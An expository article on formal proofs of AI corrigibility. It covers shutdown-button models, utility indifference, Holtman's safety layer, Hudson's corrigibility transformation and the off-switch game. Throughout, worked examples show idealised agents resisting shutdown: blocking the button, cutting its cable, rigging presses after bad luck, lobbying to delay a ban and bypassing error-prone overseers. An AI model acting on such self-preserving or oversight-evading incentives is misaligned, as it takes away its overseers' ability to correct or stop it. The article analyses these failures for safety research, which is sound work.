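# Formal verification of corrigibility: what a proof would need to establish and how it could fail

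## What a proof of corrigibility would have to show

An AI system is corrigible if it lets the people entitled to correct it, modify it or shut it down do so without resisting, evading or manipulating them. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Tests only sample situations, and a capable system may not face the situation that matters most, a serious attempt to shut it down, until after deployment. A proof covers every situation that its assumptions allow, so its value depends on those assumptions.

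Formal work often aims at one of two related properties that are easier to write down than corrigibility itself. Shutdown compliance means the system stops on command and does not interfere with whether the command is given. Low impact means the system does its task while changing little else in the world.

The research problem got its name in October 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, released a paper by three of its researchers and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014), presented corrigibility as "a new problem area". The paper, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), appeared at a workshop the following January. It defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist.

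### Why a fixed goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

An agent that ranks its plans by how well they serve a goal, such as sorting parcels, tends to favour plans that keep it switched on, because it can't sort parcels while it is off. These include any plans that disable its off switch. Russell (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, stresses that this self-preservation follows from maximising expected utility and needs no built-in survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to modification, because the agent judges a proposed change to its goal by its current goal, and by that measure a future self with a different goal usually does worse.

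A goal can lead an agent to resist shutdown only if the agent knows about the shutdown switch and can interfere with it. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts a hypothetical robot with MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. MuZero presumably does not know that people could shut it down, and it has no means of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Thornley lists several ways an agent could interfere, including disabling the switch, blocking access to the power source, copying itself to new servers, and making promises or threats. Words like "know" and "want", when applied to an agent, are shorthand for how it acts, and the argument does not require the machine to have an inner life.

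### A robot with a stop button

Most of the proofs in this field concern a Markov decision process, a model of the world made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. A warehouse robot gives a small example. It has three states:

- Open: the robot is running and the staff can reach its stop button.
- Blocked: the robot is running and a pallet stands in front of the button.
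- Stopped: the robot is off, for good.

In the open state the robot has three actions. It can sort a parcel, which earns a reward of 1 and carries a 10% chance that someone presses the button during that step. It can push the pallet in front of the button, which earns nothing in that step but stops anyone from reaching the button afterwards. Or it can press the button itself, which also earns nothing. In the blocked state it sorts a parcel at every step from then on, and in the stopped state it earns nothing. If the robot could not see which state it was in, the process would be "partially observable".

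A policy maps what the agent has observed to what it does; for this robot, it assigns one action to each state. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or history. Here that number is the sum of the rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility within the model.

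If the robot always leaves the button alone, it earns one parcel now and, with probability 0.9, is in the same position one step later. Its expected utility V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9γV, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.9γ). If it blocks the button first, it loses one step and then sorts forever, which is worth γ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, leaving the button alone is worth about 5.3 and blocking it is worth 9, so the optimal policy blocks the button. With γ = 0.5, the values are about 1.8 and 1, so the optimal policy leaves the button alone. The optimal policy switches at a discount factor of about 0.76.

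So an impatient robot is safe in this model, but it would do poorly at any job whose benefits come late. Thornley proves a general version of this trade-off, in which agents patient enough to be useful will accept early losses to prevent or cause a later press of the button, and more patient agents will accept larger losses.

Paying the robot to stop looks like an easy repair. Let the designer add a single reward at the moment the robot stops, whoever pressed the button. With γ = 0.9 the three policies then have these values:

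| Payment for stopping | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Press the button oneself | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 9.0 | 0.0 | Block |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | Leave alone |
| 20 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 18.0 | Press |

If the reward for shutting down is 20, the robot switches itself off and the parcels stay where they are. A reward of 10 works because running forever is also worth 10, so the robot gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other, and it would lose a step of work by interfering in either way. Researchers call this balancing utility indifference.

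### The five requirements of 2015

The table shows two opposite ways to fail, and the 2015 paper has a requirement against each. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong looked for a utility function that would make an agent meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent the press.
3. It does not try to cause the press.
4. It passes the property on, so that any sub-agent it builds, copies or starts, and any later version of itself, also obeys the button.
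5. Otherwise it does its normal task.

The requirement about sub-agents closes a loophole that is easy to miss in a small model. If the warehouse robot can assemble a second sorter without a button, sorting will continue even if the first robot always lets the staff stop it. Inspecting only the first robot would not reveal this problem.

If the agent didn't also have to work normally, the problem would be trivial, since a block of concrete meets the other four requirements. Thornley adds a practical concern that if the only shutdownable agents available are useless, developers may choose to build useful agents that aren't shutdownable.

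Meeting all five requirements does not make an agent fully corrigible. Thornley notes that corrigibility in the 2015 paper also requires the agent to repair a broken button and let people modify its architecture. A proof of the five requirements would establish only shutdown compliance, extended to sub-agents and successors.

Soares and his co-authors examined several candidate utility functions but could not show that any of them met all their requirements, and they described the problem as "wide-open". Progress since then has been uneven. On 30 September 2026, Max Harms, who manages the Corrigibility Research Fund, announced a round of awards in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026). He does not count any publication of the past year as a huge leap in understanding corrigibility, but he gives $14,000 to Rubi Hudson for what he considers perhaps the clearest advance, a way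 of constructing goals that accept updates. This is one fund manager's judgement, as Harms himself says of the awards.

### Theorems about agents and proofs about programs

"Provably corrigible" can mean two rather different things.

A proof about corrigibility can be a theorem about a class of ideal agents. Such a theorem states conditions under which every agent behaves in a certain way, and proving it doesn't require examining any actual machine. Thornley's First Theorem has this form. It concerns a state in which the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed, and in which these actions change only the probability of a press. One condition is that the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available. Another is that the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step and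 takes that into account now. Given these and some further conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.

That result is a warning, and Thornley also uses it as a guide to design. We can be no more confident that an agent will leave the button alone than we are that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions.

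The phrase can also refer to verifying one particular program. The verifier proves that the finished program's output satisfies the specification, the formal statement of the property, in every situation the model allows. This is easy for the warehouse robot, whose policy is a table with three rows. The verifier only has to check whether the row for the open state contains "sort". This check does not depend on the robot's goal, its patience or its reward for stopping.

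Real policies are much more complex than a table with three rows. Suppose a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of trained numerical weights, controls the robot from a greyscale camera image of 100 by 100 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images is a one followed by about 24,000 zeros. The verifier cannot check them one by one, so it has to reason about whole regions of inputs at once. It also needs a formal description of which images show a button that the staff can reach, and producing that description may be harder.

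Theorems about ideal agents avoid this difficulty, but they don't show whether any particular machine is such an agent. Thornley expects a solution to combine conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that those conditions produce shutdownable behaviour, and a training regimen that produces agents meeting the conditions, of which only the proof is purely mathematical.

### Five claims behind a guarantee

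For a proof to guarantee anything about a system in use, five claims have to be true together:

1. The specification captures what people want.
2. The model of the world and of the humans in it omits nothing that matters.
3. The theorem is correct, and its conditions can all hold at once.
4. The deployed system is one that the theorem covers.
5. The system remains covered after retraining, copying and the addition of new tools.

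A published proof argues for claim 3. The other four claims usually appear as assumptions, if they appear at all, and the guarantee does not hold if any one of them is false.

Omissions from the model (claim 2) can be ordinary. The payment of 10 kept the robot from blocking the button because each parcel was worth 1. If the warehouse starts to handle parcels worth 2 and nobody adjusts the payment, leaving the button alone is worth about 15.3 and blocking it is worth 18, so the optimal policy blocks the button again. The original proof is still correct for the original numbers. The humans are harder to model than the parcels. In the example they press the button with a fixed probability of 10%, so the robot cannot talk them out of it, and a proof in that model could not address manipulation of the staff.

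Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a design in which an AI system tries to serve a human whose values it has to infer. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* starts from the finding that an optimal CIRL agent is corrigible under a certain formulation of the problem. It then varies three assumptions: that the game happens only once, that the human is rational, and that human feedback carries no penalty. Minor changes to these assumptions can lead to incorrigible agents. The result covers one family of proofs, and others may be sturdier, but it suggests checking how much a theorem's assumptions can change before its conclusion fails.

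Claim 3 has two halves, and readers tend to check only the first. A proof can be valid at every step and still guarantee nothing, because anything follows from conditions that contradict each other. For example, a theorem might cover robots that maximise the original parcel reward with a discount factor of 0.9, face the choice described above, and never block the button. No such robot exists, so any statement about all of them is true, and the guarantee is vacuous. (A bound that excludes nothing, such as "the robot blocks the button with probability at most 1", is also vacuous.) The contradiction is obvious in a model with three states but can be hard to spot in a long list of plausible axioms. Thornley's theorems illustrate this by showing that seemingly innocuous conditions lead to interference with the button. The remedy is to exhibit at least one agent that meets every condition, preferably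 one that also does something useful.

For current AI, the hardest claim to establish is probably that the theorem covers the deployed system (claim 4). The theorems are about ideal agents with a utility function that somebody wrote down, whereas a learned agent gets its policy from training, without anyone specifying its goal or rule of action. Thornley describes deep learning as an enormous automated process of trial and error, whose overseers have little idea what goes on inside the result. Training a network with a reward function from a theorem does not guarantee that the network maximises that reward, or maximises anything. Behaviour in tests can be evidence that the theorem does not cover the system, as when language models express a desire to avoid shutdown, but good behaviour in tests does not establish that it does.

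A system that the theorem covers at release will still change afterwards. Wee's *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus* describes a commercial case that applies directly to claim 5. A business permits an AI agent to place orders of up to £50,000 each with approved suppliers, and the agent checks a live register of suppliers before every order. A later update, meant to reduce delays, lets the agent rely on each supplier's approval status as stored when the supplier joined. The change passes technical review. Months later a supplier fails its checks and is removed from the register, but the agent sends it another order for £40,000. The agent still has the same account, credentials and spending limit, even though the update removed the register check that justified them.

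Writing about legal authority, Wee argues that a business should record in advance which changes require it to reconsider an agent's mandate. Someone must likewise decide which changes call for a new proof of corrigibility, because a theorem about last month's weights covers only last month's system. Wee also cites an example from joint guidance by six cyber security agencies, in which a company assesses a purchasing agent's broad privileges only at deployment and an attacker later exploits them through a compromised low-risk tool. This could happen without any change to the weights.

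### When the principal dies

Claim 1 is harder to state than it may look, because "stop when told to" doesn't settle every case. *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, a post by Harms (November 2026), considers what a corrigible agent should do after it watches the death of its principal, the human whose corrections it is there to accept.

In his proposal to make corrigibility an AI system's only goal, Harms describes what the agent should do when its principal dies. It tries to leave a note saying that it no longer has a principal, in case it is mistaken, and finishes any order it was carrying out. Then it shuts down. If the principal had named a successor, the agent becomes corrigible to the successor instead, and if he had told it to self-destruct on his death, it does that. The agent would treat a long unexplained absence the same way as a death.

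He has since changed his mind. His current best guess is that the agent should stop all external action, much as if it had shut down, but stay aware of its surroundings and able to think. He favors this mainly because the agent may be wrong about the death, and people can correct the mistake more easily if the agent can still listen. He gives this view in a post he says he wrote quickly, and he reports a debate with someone whose position is close to his old one.

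The older answer, shutdown, has some advantages over passivity. The agent's belief that its principal is dead could itself result from a fault, and a passive agent keeps running with that fault. Passivity is also harder to specify. Someone has to define "external action" and decide whether answering a question counts as one. Someone also has to decide who may end the passivity, since the one person with clear authority is dead. Shutdown avoids most of these questions, but it closes the channel through which a correction might have come.

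A proof has to use one specification or the other, because no system can satisfy both. One requires the system to reach the stopped state after the death, and the other requires it to keep processing what it observes. The five requirements of 2015 do not settle which to choose. Read literally, they lead to a third outcome, in which the warehouse robot carries on with its normal task of sorting parcels because nobody has pressed the button.

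Harms draws an analogy to an agent that starts up for the first time and concludes that its makers mistakenly left an important part of the definition of corrigibility underspecified. That agent can also shut down, or go quiet and wait for someone to explain.

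## Making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button

The warehouse robot's fixed reward for stopping failed once the parcels became more valuable. The agent can avoid this by calculating the reward itself, so that stopping is always worth as much as the agent would have expected from continuing to run.

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) develops the idea through the example of a person ready to blow up an AI system if it turns against its makers. Before defecting, a capable system would disable the detonator or stop the person. It would have no reason to do either if it valued an explosion exactly as much as a successful defection. The construction requires access to the system's utility function u but not an understanding of it, which is useful because u may be far too complicated for anyone to understand.

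Armstrong ties the explosion to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, whose outcome is 1 (the explosives very probably go off) or 0. Take all the possible worlds that share one history up to the measurement. Let U₁ be the expected utility of the worlds with outcome 1, and U₀ that of the worlds with outcome 0. The new utility function v equals u, except that in the worlds with outcome 1

v = u − U₁ + U₀

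The expected value of v in those worlds is U₁ − U₁ + U₀ = U₀, the same as in the other worlds. So before the measurement, an agent that maximises v makes the same decisions whatever the probability of an explosion.

### The compensating term

Soares and colleagues apply the method to a button that the agent can influence. In their model the agent takes an action a, then observes whether someone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. One utility function, U_N, scores the normal task, and another, U_S, scores shutting down. The agent maximises a combination of them:

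- if nobody presses, U = U_N
- if someone presses, U = U_S + f(a)

The compensating term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Here E[U_N | no press; a] is the expected task value after action a, given that nobody presses the button. Adding this term makes up for the task value the agent loses by shutting down. The subtracted term cancels the value the agent would get from the shutdown itself, so the agent has no reason to seek one.

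The proof of indifference takes two lines:

E[U | press; a] = E[U_S | press; a] + f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a]

E[U | no press; a] = E[U_N | no press; a]

Both lines end in the same quantity, so the probability of a press drops out of the calculation, and the agent picks the action with the highest E[U_N | no press; a]. It won't give up any task value to make a press more likely or less likely.

The definition is not circular, even though f(a) depends on what the agent would do after a press, which depends on U, which contains f(a). By the time the agent picks its final action, a is in the past, so f(a) is a constant and can't change which final action is best. After a press, the agent therefore picks the final action that maximizes U_S, and that choice determines f(a).

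### Cutting the cable for a gain of 0.1

Suppose the warehouse robot's normal plan has a task value of 10. A cable from the button to the conveyor belt lies across the robot's path, and the robot could work slightly faster by cutting it, for a task value of 10.1. If someone then pressed the button, the robot would still detect the press and stop itself, but the conveyor would keep running. The designers consider that a disaster, so they set U_S at 0 for a complete stop and at −1,000 for a stop with the conveyor running.

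| | Keep the cable | Cut the cable |
|---|---|---|
| Task value if nobody presses | 10 | 10.1 |
| Shutdown value if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensating term f(a) | 10 | 1,010.1 |
| Total if someone presses | 10 | 10.1 |
| Total if nobody presses | 10 | 10.1 |

The robot cuts the cable. The loss of 1,000 makes no difference because f(a) increases to offset it, as it would for a loss of a million. If the cut also kept the robot from registering a press, only the last row would apply, and the robot would still cut the cable because 10.1 is greater than 10.

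Soares and colleagues prove more generally that any gain in task value, however small, outweighs any loss of the ability to shut down. Their example is an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery halt on command. The agent therefore fails outright to meet the requirement about sub-agents and successors, one of the five from 2015.

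Two other requirements hold, with reservations. After someone presses the button, the agent follows only U_S, so it shuts down as far as it still can. Before then, it does its normal task, but it behaves exactly like an agent that is certain nobody will ever press the button.

That leaves the requirements not to prevent a press and not to cause one. The two-line proof doesn't guarantee both. It shows that the agent won't give up task value to change the probability of a press, but the agent can still gain by changing which events coincide with a press. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot earns 10 (heads) or nothing (tails), and the robot observes the coin and the button at the same moment. If it just watches, its expected task value is 5. It could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. "No press" then implies heads, so E[U_N | no press; a] is 10,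 and the robot builds the arm.

The arm has no effect on the coin, but the robot's calculation treats a press after bad luck as if it had prevented the bad luck. For the same reason, the robot would remove an arm that presses the button on heads. It can even accept a one-in-a-million gamble by arranging a press for every other outcome. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after each disappointing result, so that people press the button for it.

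Soares and colleagues suspect that the coin problem could be fixed if the agent considered what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of what is probably true given that nobody has. They find the cable problem harder, because compensating the agent for lost shutdown value is central to the method. They note that a later version of utility indifference avoids the cable problem but gives the agent reason to act on incorrect beliefs and take bad gambles.

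Two of the requirements also conflict. An agent that works exactly like a normal maximiser until someone presses the button will use no resources to make sure it can shut down. A solution therefore has to let it use some, but nobody has settled how much. With no limit, the agent could use up its resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

Designers could also add a penalty for cutting cables. A penalty in U_S is useless because the compensating term cancels it, but one in U_N would stop the robot in the example. Soares and colleagues advise against relying on such penalties because they leave the agent with a reason to look for harmful actions that fall just outside the penalty's definition. They compare this approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

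### Holtman's safety layer

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020; first released in 2019) keeps the compensating term but changes how the agent calculates it, and still adds a penalty. Its test case is an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. In each step, the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, build ten electric cars, worth 1 each, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby the public. People press a button at the end of step 6, unless the agent's lobbying changes the date. The button stands for a ban on petrol cars, and once it is pressed, each petrol car counts as −2.

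Without compensation, the agent lobbies to delay the button press, even when one lobbying action moves it by only a tenth of a step. Balancing the rewards by hand stops the lobbying only when an electric car built after the press is worth exactly 2.0. At 1.5 the agent lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one.

Holtman's compensating term adds the value, from the moment of the press, of continuing under the normal reward function and subtracts the value of continuing under the shutdown reward function. It doesn't condition on "no press", which removes a defect that Armstrong pointed out in 2010. If the agent is certain of a press, the expected value given no press is an average over impossible worlds, and calculating it means dividing zero by zero. An agent that predicts its universe perfectly, like the one in the factory, routinely runs into this problem. With the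 new term, the factory agent builds petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards, and it doesn't lobby at any level of lobbying power in the comparison.

The agent does lose some efficiency. In one run, just before the ban, it gives up a step of production to improve the petrol line, although it will never use the improvement.

Holtman also moves the reward function inside the world, where the agent or anyone else could alter it. In the 2015 model, the utility function lies outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman argues that this is partly why the 2015 analysis found no incentive to preserve shutdown behaviour. In his model, the agent uses its current reward function to judge a successor, so a successor whose reward function has a damaged shutdown part scores lower. He proves this for a choice between two otherwise equivalent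 actions, provided there is some chance that the button will be pressed.

He adds a sixth requirement to the five, that the agent maintain the sensors and actuators (the machinery it acts through) needed for a minimally successful shutdown. He enforces this by subtracting 10,000 from the normal reward in any state where an agent with the shutdown reward function could not reach a minimum score. In one simulation, something will disable electric car production at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car. The agent does so if its reward includes the deduction, but otherwise keeps the car and loses the production line.

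| Requirement | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Shut down when someone presses | Proof |
| Do not prevent a press | Design advice: make it costly to disable the button |
| Do not cause a press | Design advice: make it costly to press the button |
| Pass the property on | Proof that the agent has a reason to keep its shutdown reward; for sub-agents, partly an expectation |
| Otherwise do the normal task | Proof, apart from the effect of the deduction |
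| Keep shutdown machinery working | The deduction, illustrated by simulation |

The proofs for shutdown and normal work assume three conditions. The agent must always have a best action that leaves its reward function unchanged. Neither the rewards nor the behaviour of the rest of the world may depend on which reward function the agent has.

Under those conditions, the argument works backwards in time. After the press, only shutdown rewards remain, so the agent acts like a pure shutdown agent. At the press, neither part of the compensating term depends on the next action, so the term doesn't affect the choice. The shutdown value cancels, and the total equals the value of carrying on normally. Before the press, every future with a press is therefore worth as much as the corresponding future without one, so the agent makes the same choices as an agent with only the normal reward function.

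None of this shows that the agent leaves the button alone. Holtman ran simulations, without the deduction, in which the agent could press the button or permanently disable it, and either action also affected production during that step. If production fell by 1%, the agent did neither. If production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent, and if it rose by 1%, pressing and disabling the button became its best actions. The earlier example of the robot's cable has the same problem. The deduction would not obviously help, since it depends on whether a shutdown agent could do its job, which disabling the button doesn't change.

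Another gap is that the agent may have no incentive to build sub-agents that can be stopped. Given two equally expensive second production lines, one that obeys a stop signal and one that doesn't, the agent with the deduction builds the one that obeys. But if the sub-agent makes only petrol engines, the rewards don't favour a stop function, because the shutdown reward counts only finished cars. Here Holtman relies on the expectation that a capable agent would want to redirect its sub-agents anyway.

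Holtman discovered a stranger failure when he could not complete the proof without the condition that the world treats all three reward functions alike. Without that condition, if the agent can build a device that detects the shutdown reward function and then sabotages electric car production, it does so. The sabotage lowers the value that the compensating term subtracts, so the compensation rises, and the agent lobbies for an early button press to collect it sooner. The LessWrong wiki's article *Utility indifference* attributes an argument against a closely related formula to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and includes the warning "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". In an appendix, Holtman calculates both futures with the agent's actual reward function in place, so such a device has nothing to detect.

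The simulator that produced these runs was developed alongside the proofs. In its first version, small floating-point rounding errors made the button press appear one step late in a few runs. The second version handles these errors better. The effect was minor, but the proofs assume exact arithmetic. Indifference requires two values to be equal, and a rounding error can make either one larger. Rounding also affects the programs that verify neural networks.

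### The dispute over what the proof shows

The paper's abstract promises a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", which some readers doubted. One critic objected in a forum discussion that the paper calls an agent corrigible after showing only that it satisfies a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. The critic also asked how the agent could tell whether people had pressed the off switch or a rock had fallen on it, if the
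switch reaches the agent as a single 0 or 1. The critic had read about six pages and was mainly judging the abstract.

The author replied that the description was broadly correct and that the practice was normal for mathematics. He had taken five properties from the 2015 paper, added one, and constructed an agent that meets them under stated conditions. He offers a low but non-zero risk of failure, since nobody can prove perfect safety in a world that may contain forces able to damage the agent. He pointed out that existing AI systems routinely recognise simple signals such as a stop button. He advised against building a system that rebuilds its own reasoning from the ground up.

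The two agreed on what the theorem proves but disagreed on how much the word "corrigible" leads a reader to expect. The reply about stop buttons answers only part of the critic's question. Engineers can make sure that an agent reads the 0 or 1 correctly, but the theorem doesn't cover cases where people order a stop and the order never becomes a 1. The opposite error, such as a rock pressing the button, would only stop the factory unnecessarily.

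### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) drops the shutdown utility function. It treats shutdown as one case of an update to the agent's goal, which consists of a reward function and a discount factor. Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions in every situation would stay the same even if requests through proper channels could no longer change the goal. The system's designer decides which channels count as proper.

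The transformation turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one in four steps:

1. Make the agent myopic, with a discount factor of 0, so that only the reward for its next action counts. Set that reward to the total discounted reward that the action is predicted to bring under the original goal. The agent behaves as before, including any blocking of the button.
2. Give it a free way to refuse. Along with every action it chooses "reject" or "accept" for any update that arrives during the action. Since refusing costs nothing, it no longer pays to block the button at a cost.
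3. Reward every action by its predicted value with the setting on "reject", whichever setting the agent has chosen. The agent is now indifferent between the settings.
4. Add a small bonus for "accept".

Free refusal removes the reason for costly blocking, as the forum post *Defining corrigible and useful goals* explains, and the reward then removes the reason to refuse. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of 0.5, the warehouse robot's options have these values:

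| Action and setting | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Sort, reject | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Sort, accept | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| Block the button, reject | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Block the button, accept | 9.0 | 9.5 |

The robot sorts parcels under both goals, but only under the transformed goal does it stop if someone presses the button. It has no reason to provoke a press, because it gets the bonus whether or not anyone presses.

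The transformation also solves the problem of the coin and the arm. If the robot builds the arm and rejects the press, the coin still lands tails half the time and the expected value is still 5. Rejecting the press is the robot's own action, so it gives no evidence about the coin. This is close to the reasoning Soares and his co-authors had hoped for. The formula also doesn't subtract a shutdown value, so the agent can't raise its reward by sabotaging its own shutdown.

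Cutting the cable, however, raises the task value by 0.1 even when the robot could refuse every press without losing reward. The transformed reward therefore also rises by 0.1, and the robot cuts the cable even when set to "accept". This doesn't contradict Hudson's theorem, because the robot would have cut the cable even if no press could change its goal, and the definition requires nothing more. Hudson acknowledges the closest case in a footnote, noting that the goal does not strictly discourage blocking updates when blocking loses no reward. Designers must therefore ensure that disrupting the update channel reduces the robot's reward. Holtman reached the same recommendation through a different argument.

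Hudson proves the main theorem for "basic" goals, meaning goals that assign no intrinsic value to preventing updates. The transformed version of a basic goal is corrigible, and an agent with it performs as well as one with the original goal until the first update request. The performance result also requires that the world respond to the agent's actions in the same way whatever the agent's goal, apart from some chance that the goal resists change. The theorem extends to partially observable worlds if the agent can observe its own goal.

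In an extension to sub-agents, the agent can refuse updates on behalf of every agent descended from it, and it receives a penalty larger than any possible gain if it creates an incorrigible one. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. Hudson raises the 2015 objection to penalties, warning that if the penalty greatly reduces the agent's performance, the list must be very thorough, because the agent has a reason to find actions that technically fall outside it.

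The theorems concern exact optimal policies, so Hudson also trained small neural networks to see whether they would learn the transformed goals. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and passes over two tiles on the way. One tile sends a proper shutdown signal and the other an improper one, each with 90% probability. The agent can press a button to disable either tile, and it can ignore the proper signal. The best behaviour is to disable the improper tile and accept the proper signal if it comes.

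Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89.06% of tests with both tiles active and in 92.19% with the improper tile already disabled. These rates are close to the maximum, since the shutdown signal came in only about 90% of tests. Agents trained with four other set-ups accepted shutdown in fewer than 10% of tests. In one of those set-ups, agents had no option to refuse, and they disabled the proper tile beforehand in 62.5% and 79.7% of tests. The option to refuse without penalty is meant to prevent this.

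In the other experiment, an agent collects fruit, and some unripe fruit triggers an update that makes the agent avoid unripe fruit from then on. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the update in 95% to 98% of trials, depending on how much fruit there was. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted it nearly as often where fruit was plentiful (96%), but in only 74% of trials where fruit was scarce.

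The version for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes broader claims. According to its abstract, *Corrigibility Transformation* covers "nearly any goal", performs optimally among corrigible goals and gives the agent a reason to allow overrides in the middle of an action. The new experiments include language models that write code, with the transformation applied through the prompt. These systems accepted shutdown and goal changes and still performed well when no update came. But a prompt only describes a goal to a model, so the result is evidence about following instructions. The theorem doesn't cover what a model will do with a goal it has read.

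### How the five claims stand

These designs support the correctness of the theorem better than they support the other four claims behind a guarantee. The proofs are short. The factory and grid agents do useful work while accepting correction, so the conditions don't seem to contradict each other.

The specification is weaker, because all three designs aim to remove the agent's reasons for influencing the button, whereas people who install a button also want it to keep working. Engineering can narrow that gap. Holtman suggests that an operations centre keep sending signed messages permitting the agent to continue, and that the agent treat their absence as a button press. If an accident breaks the line, the agent then stops, and to keep running it would have to steal or crack the signing key.

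The public in the factory model responds to lobbying by a fixed number of time steps, which leaves out most of what manipulation could mean. Hudson's condition that the world's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's goal will often be false, since people treat an agent differently once they know its goal. Hudson expects this to favour corrigible agents, because people would cooperate with them more readily. That is plausible, but it is a forecast about people that the theorem doesn't cover.

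Whether the theorems cover a deployed system depends on how closely it behaves like a perfect maximiser. The transformation helps here because a trained agent uses one estimate of an action's value for both settings, so even a bad estimate leaves "accept" ahead by the bonus. However, a bad estimate could still make pushing the pallet look better than sorting.

Armstrong expected a self-improving AI system to keep its indifference in most cases, but he cautioned that this was not automatic. The system might also undermine the purpose of indifference in other ways, for instance by valuing defection more highly in worlds where the random event never happens. Holtman tested a version of this worry by having a visitor offer the factory agent free petrol cars if it deleted its compensating term. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. After he added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the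 reward function, it refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars, but an extortionist could use a penalty that large to threaten the agent.

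## The off-switch game and the human it relies on

An indifferent agent gains nothing from a working shutdown button, so it has no reason to maintain one. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel looked for a design in which the agent would gain from keeping the button. In their off-switch game, a robot's only goal is to serve a human, but it is unsure what would serve her, so it learns something about its own goal when she reaches for the switch.

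The game lasts one round. The robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the human. She knows U and the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act without asking, for example after disabling the off switch. This is worth U.
- Switch itself off. This is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait. The human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

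Both players get the same payoff, because whatever is good for the human counts as good for the robot.

### Why waiting is at least as good

Suppose the human judges perfectly and lets the action go ahead only if U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). That is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same holds on average, whatever the robot believes about U:

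E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the human. The gap between the two sides, Δ, is the robot's incentive to wait:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

If the robot defers to the human, it gains the value of the good actions she allows, compared with switching itself off, and avoids the loss from the bad actions she stops, compared with acting at once. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

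Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the human stops the action in the one case in ten where it would do harm. So the robot waits, even though it is 90% sure she will approve.

The result depends on a link between the human's choice and U. If lightning switched the robot off one time in ten, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the robot would do better to act at once. The warehouse robot's staff pressed the button at random, so their choices, like the lightning, had no link to U. The philosopher David Thorstad later used the game to argue against Thornley, and one recent design builds on it with a reward in five ranked parts.

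### A human who makes mistakes

Now let the human err at rate p, so that she stops a good action with probability p and lets a bad one through with the same probability. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − p) × 10 − 0.1 × p × 20 = 9 − 11p

Acting at once is still worth 7. The robot stops deferring once p exceeds 2/11, or about 18%.

Of the 11 in the formula, 9 comes from the human wrongly stopping good actions and only 2 from her letting bad ones through. If she catches every bad action but also stops 23% of the good ones, waiting is worth less than 7 and the robot bypasses her. If she approves everything, waiting is worth exactly 7 and the robot loses nothing by asking. So a robot that expects its action to be good has more reason to bypass an overcautious overseer than a careless one.

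How much error the robot tolerates depends on how sure it is of the action:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Error rate at which deference ends | What the robot does beyond that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5 | 5 | 33% | Switches itself off |
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% | Acts |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts |

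Russell and his co-authors prove that a robot that is certain about what it should do defers only to a human who never errs. In their example, a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has a similar result for a robot that estimates the human's utilities from a signal she sends. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

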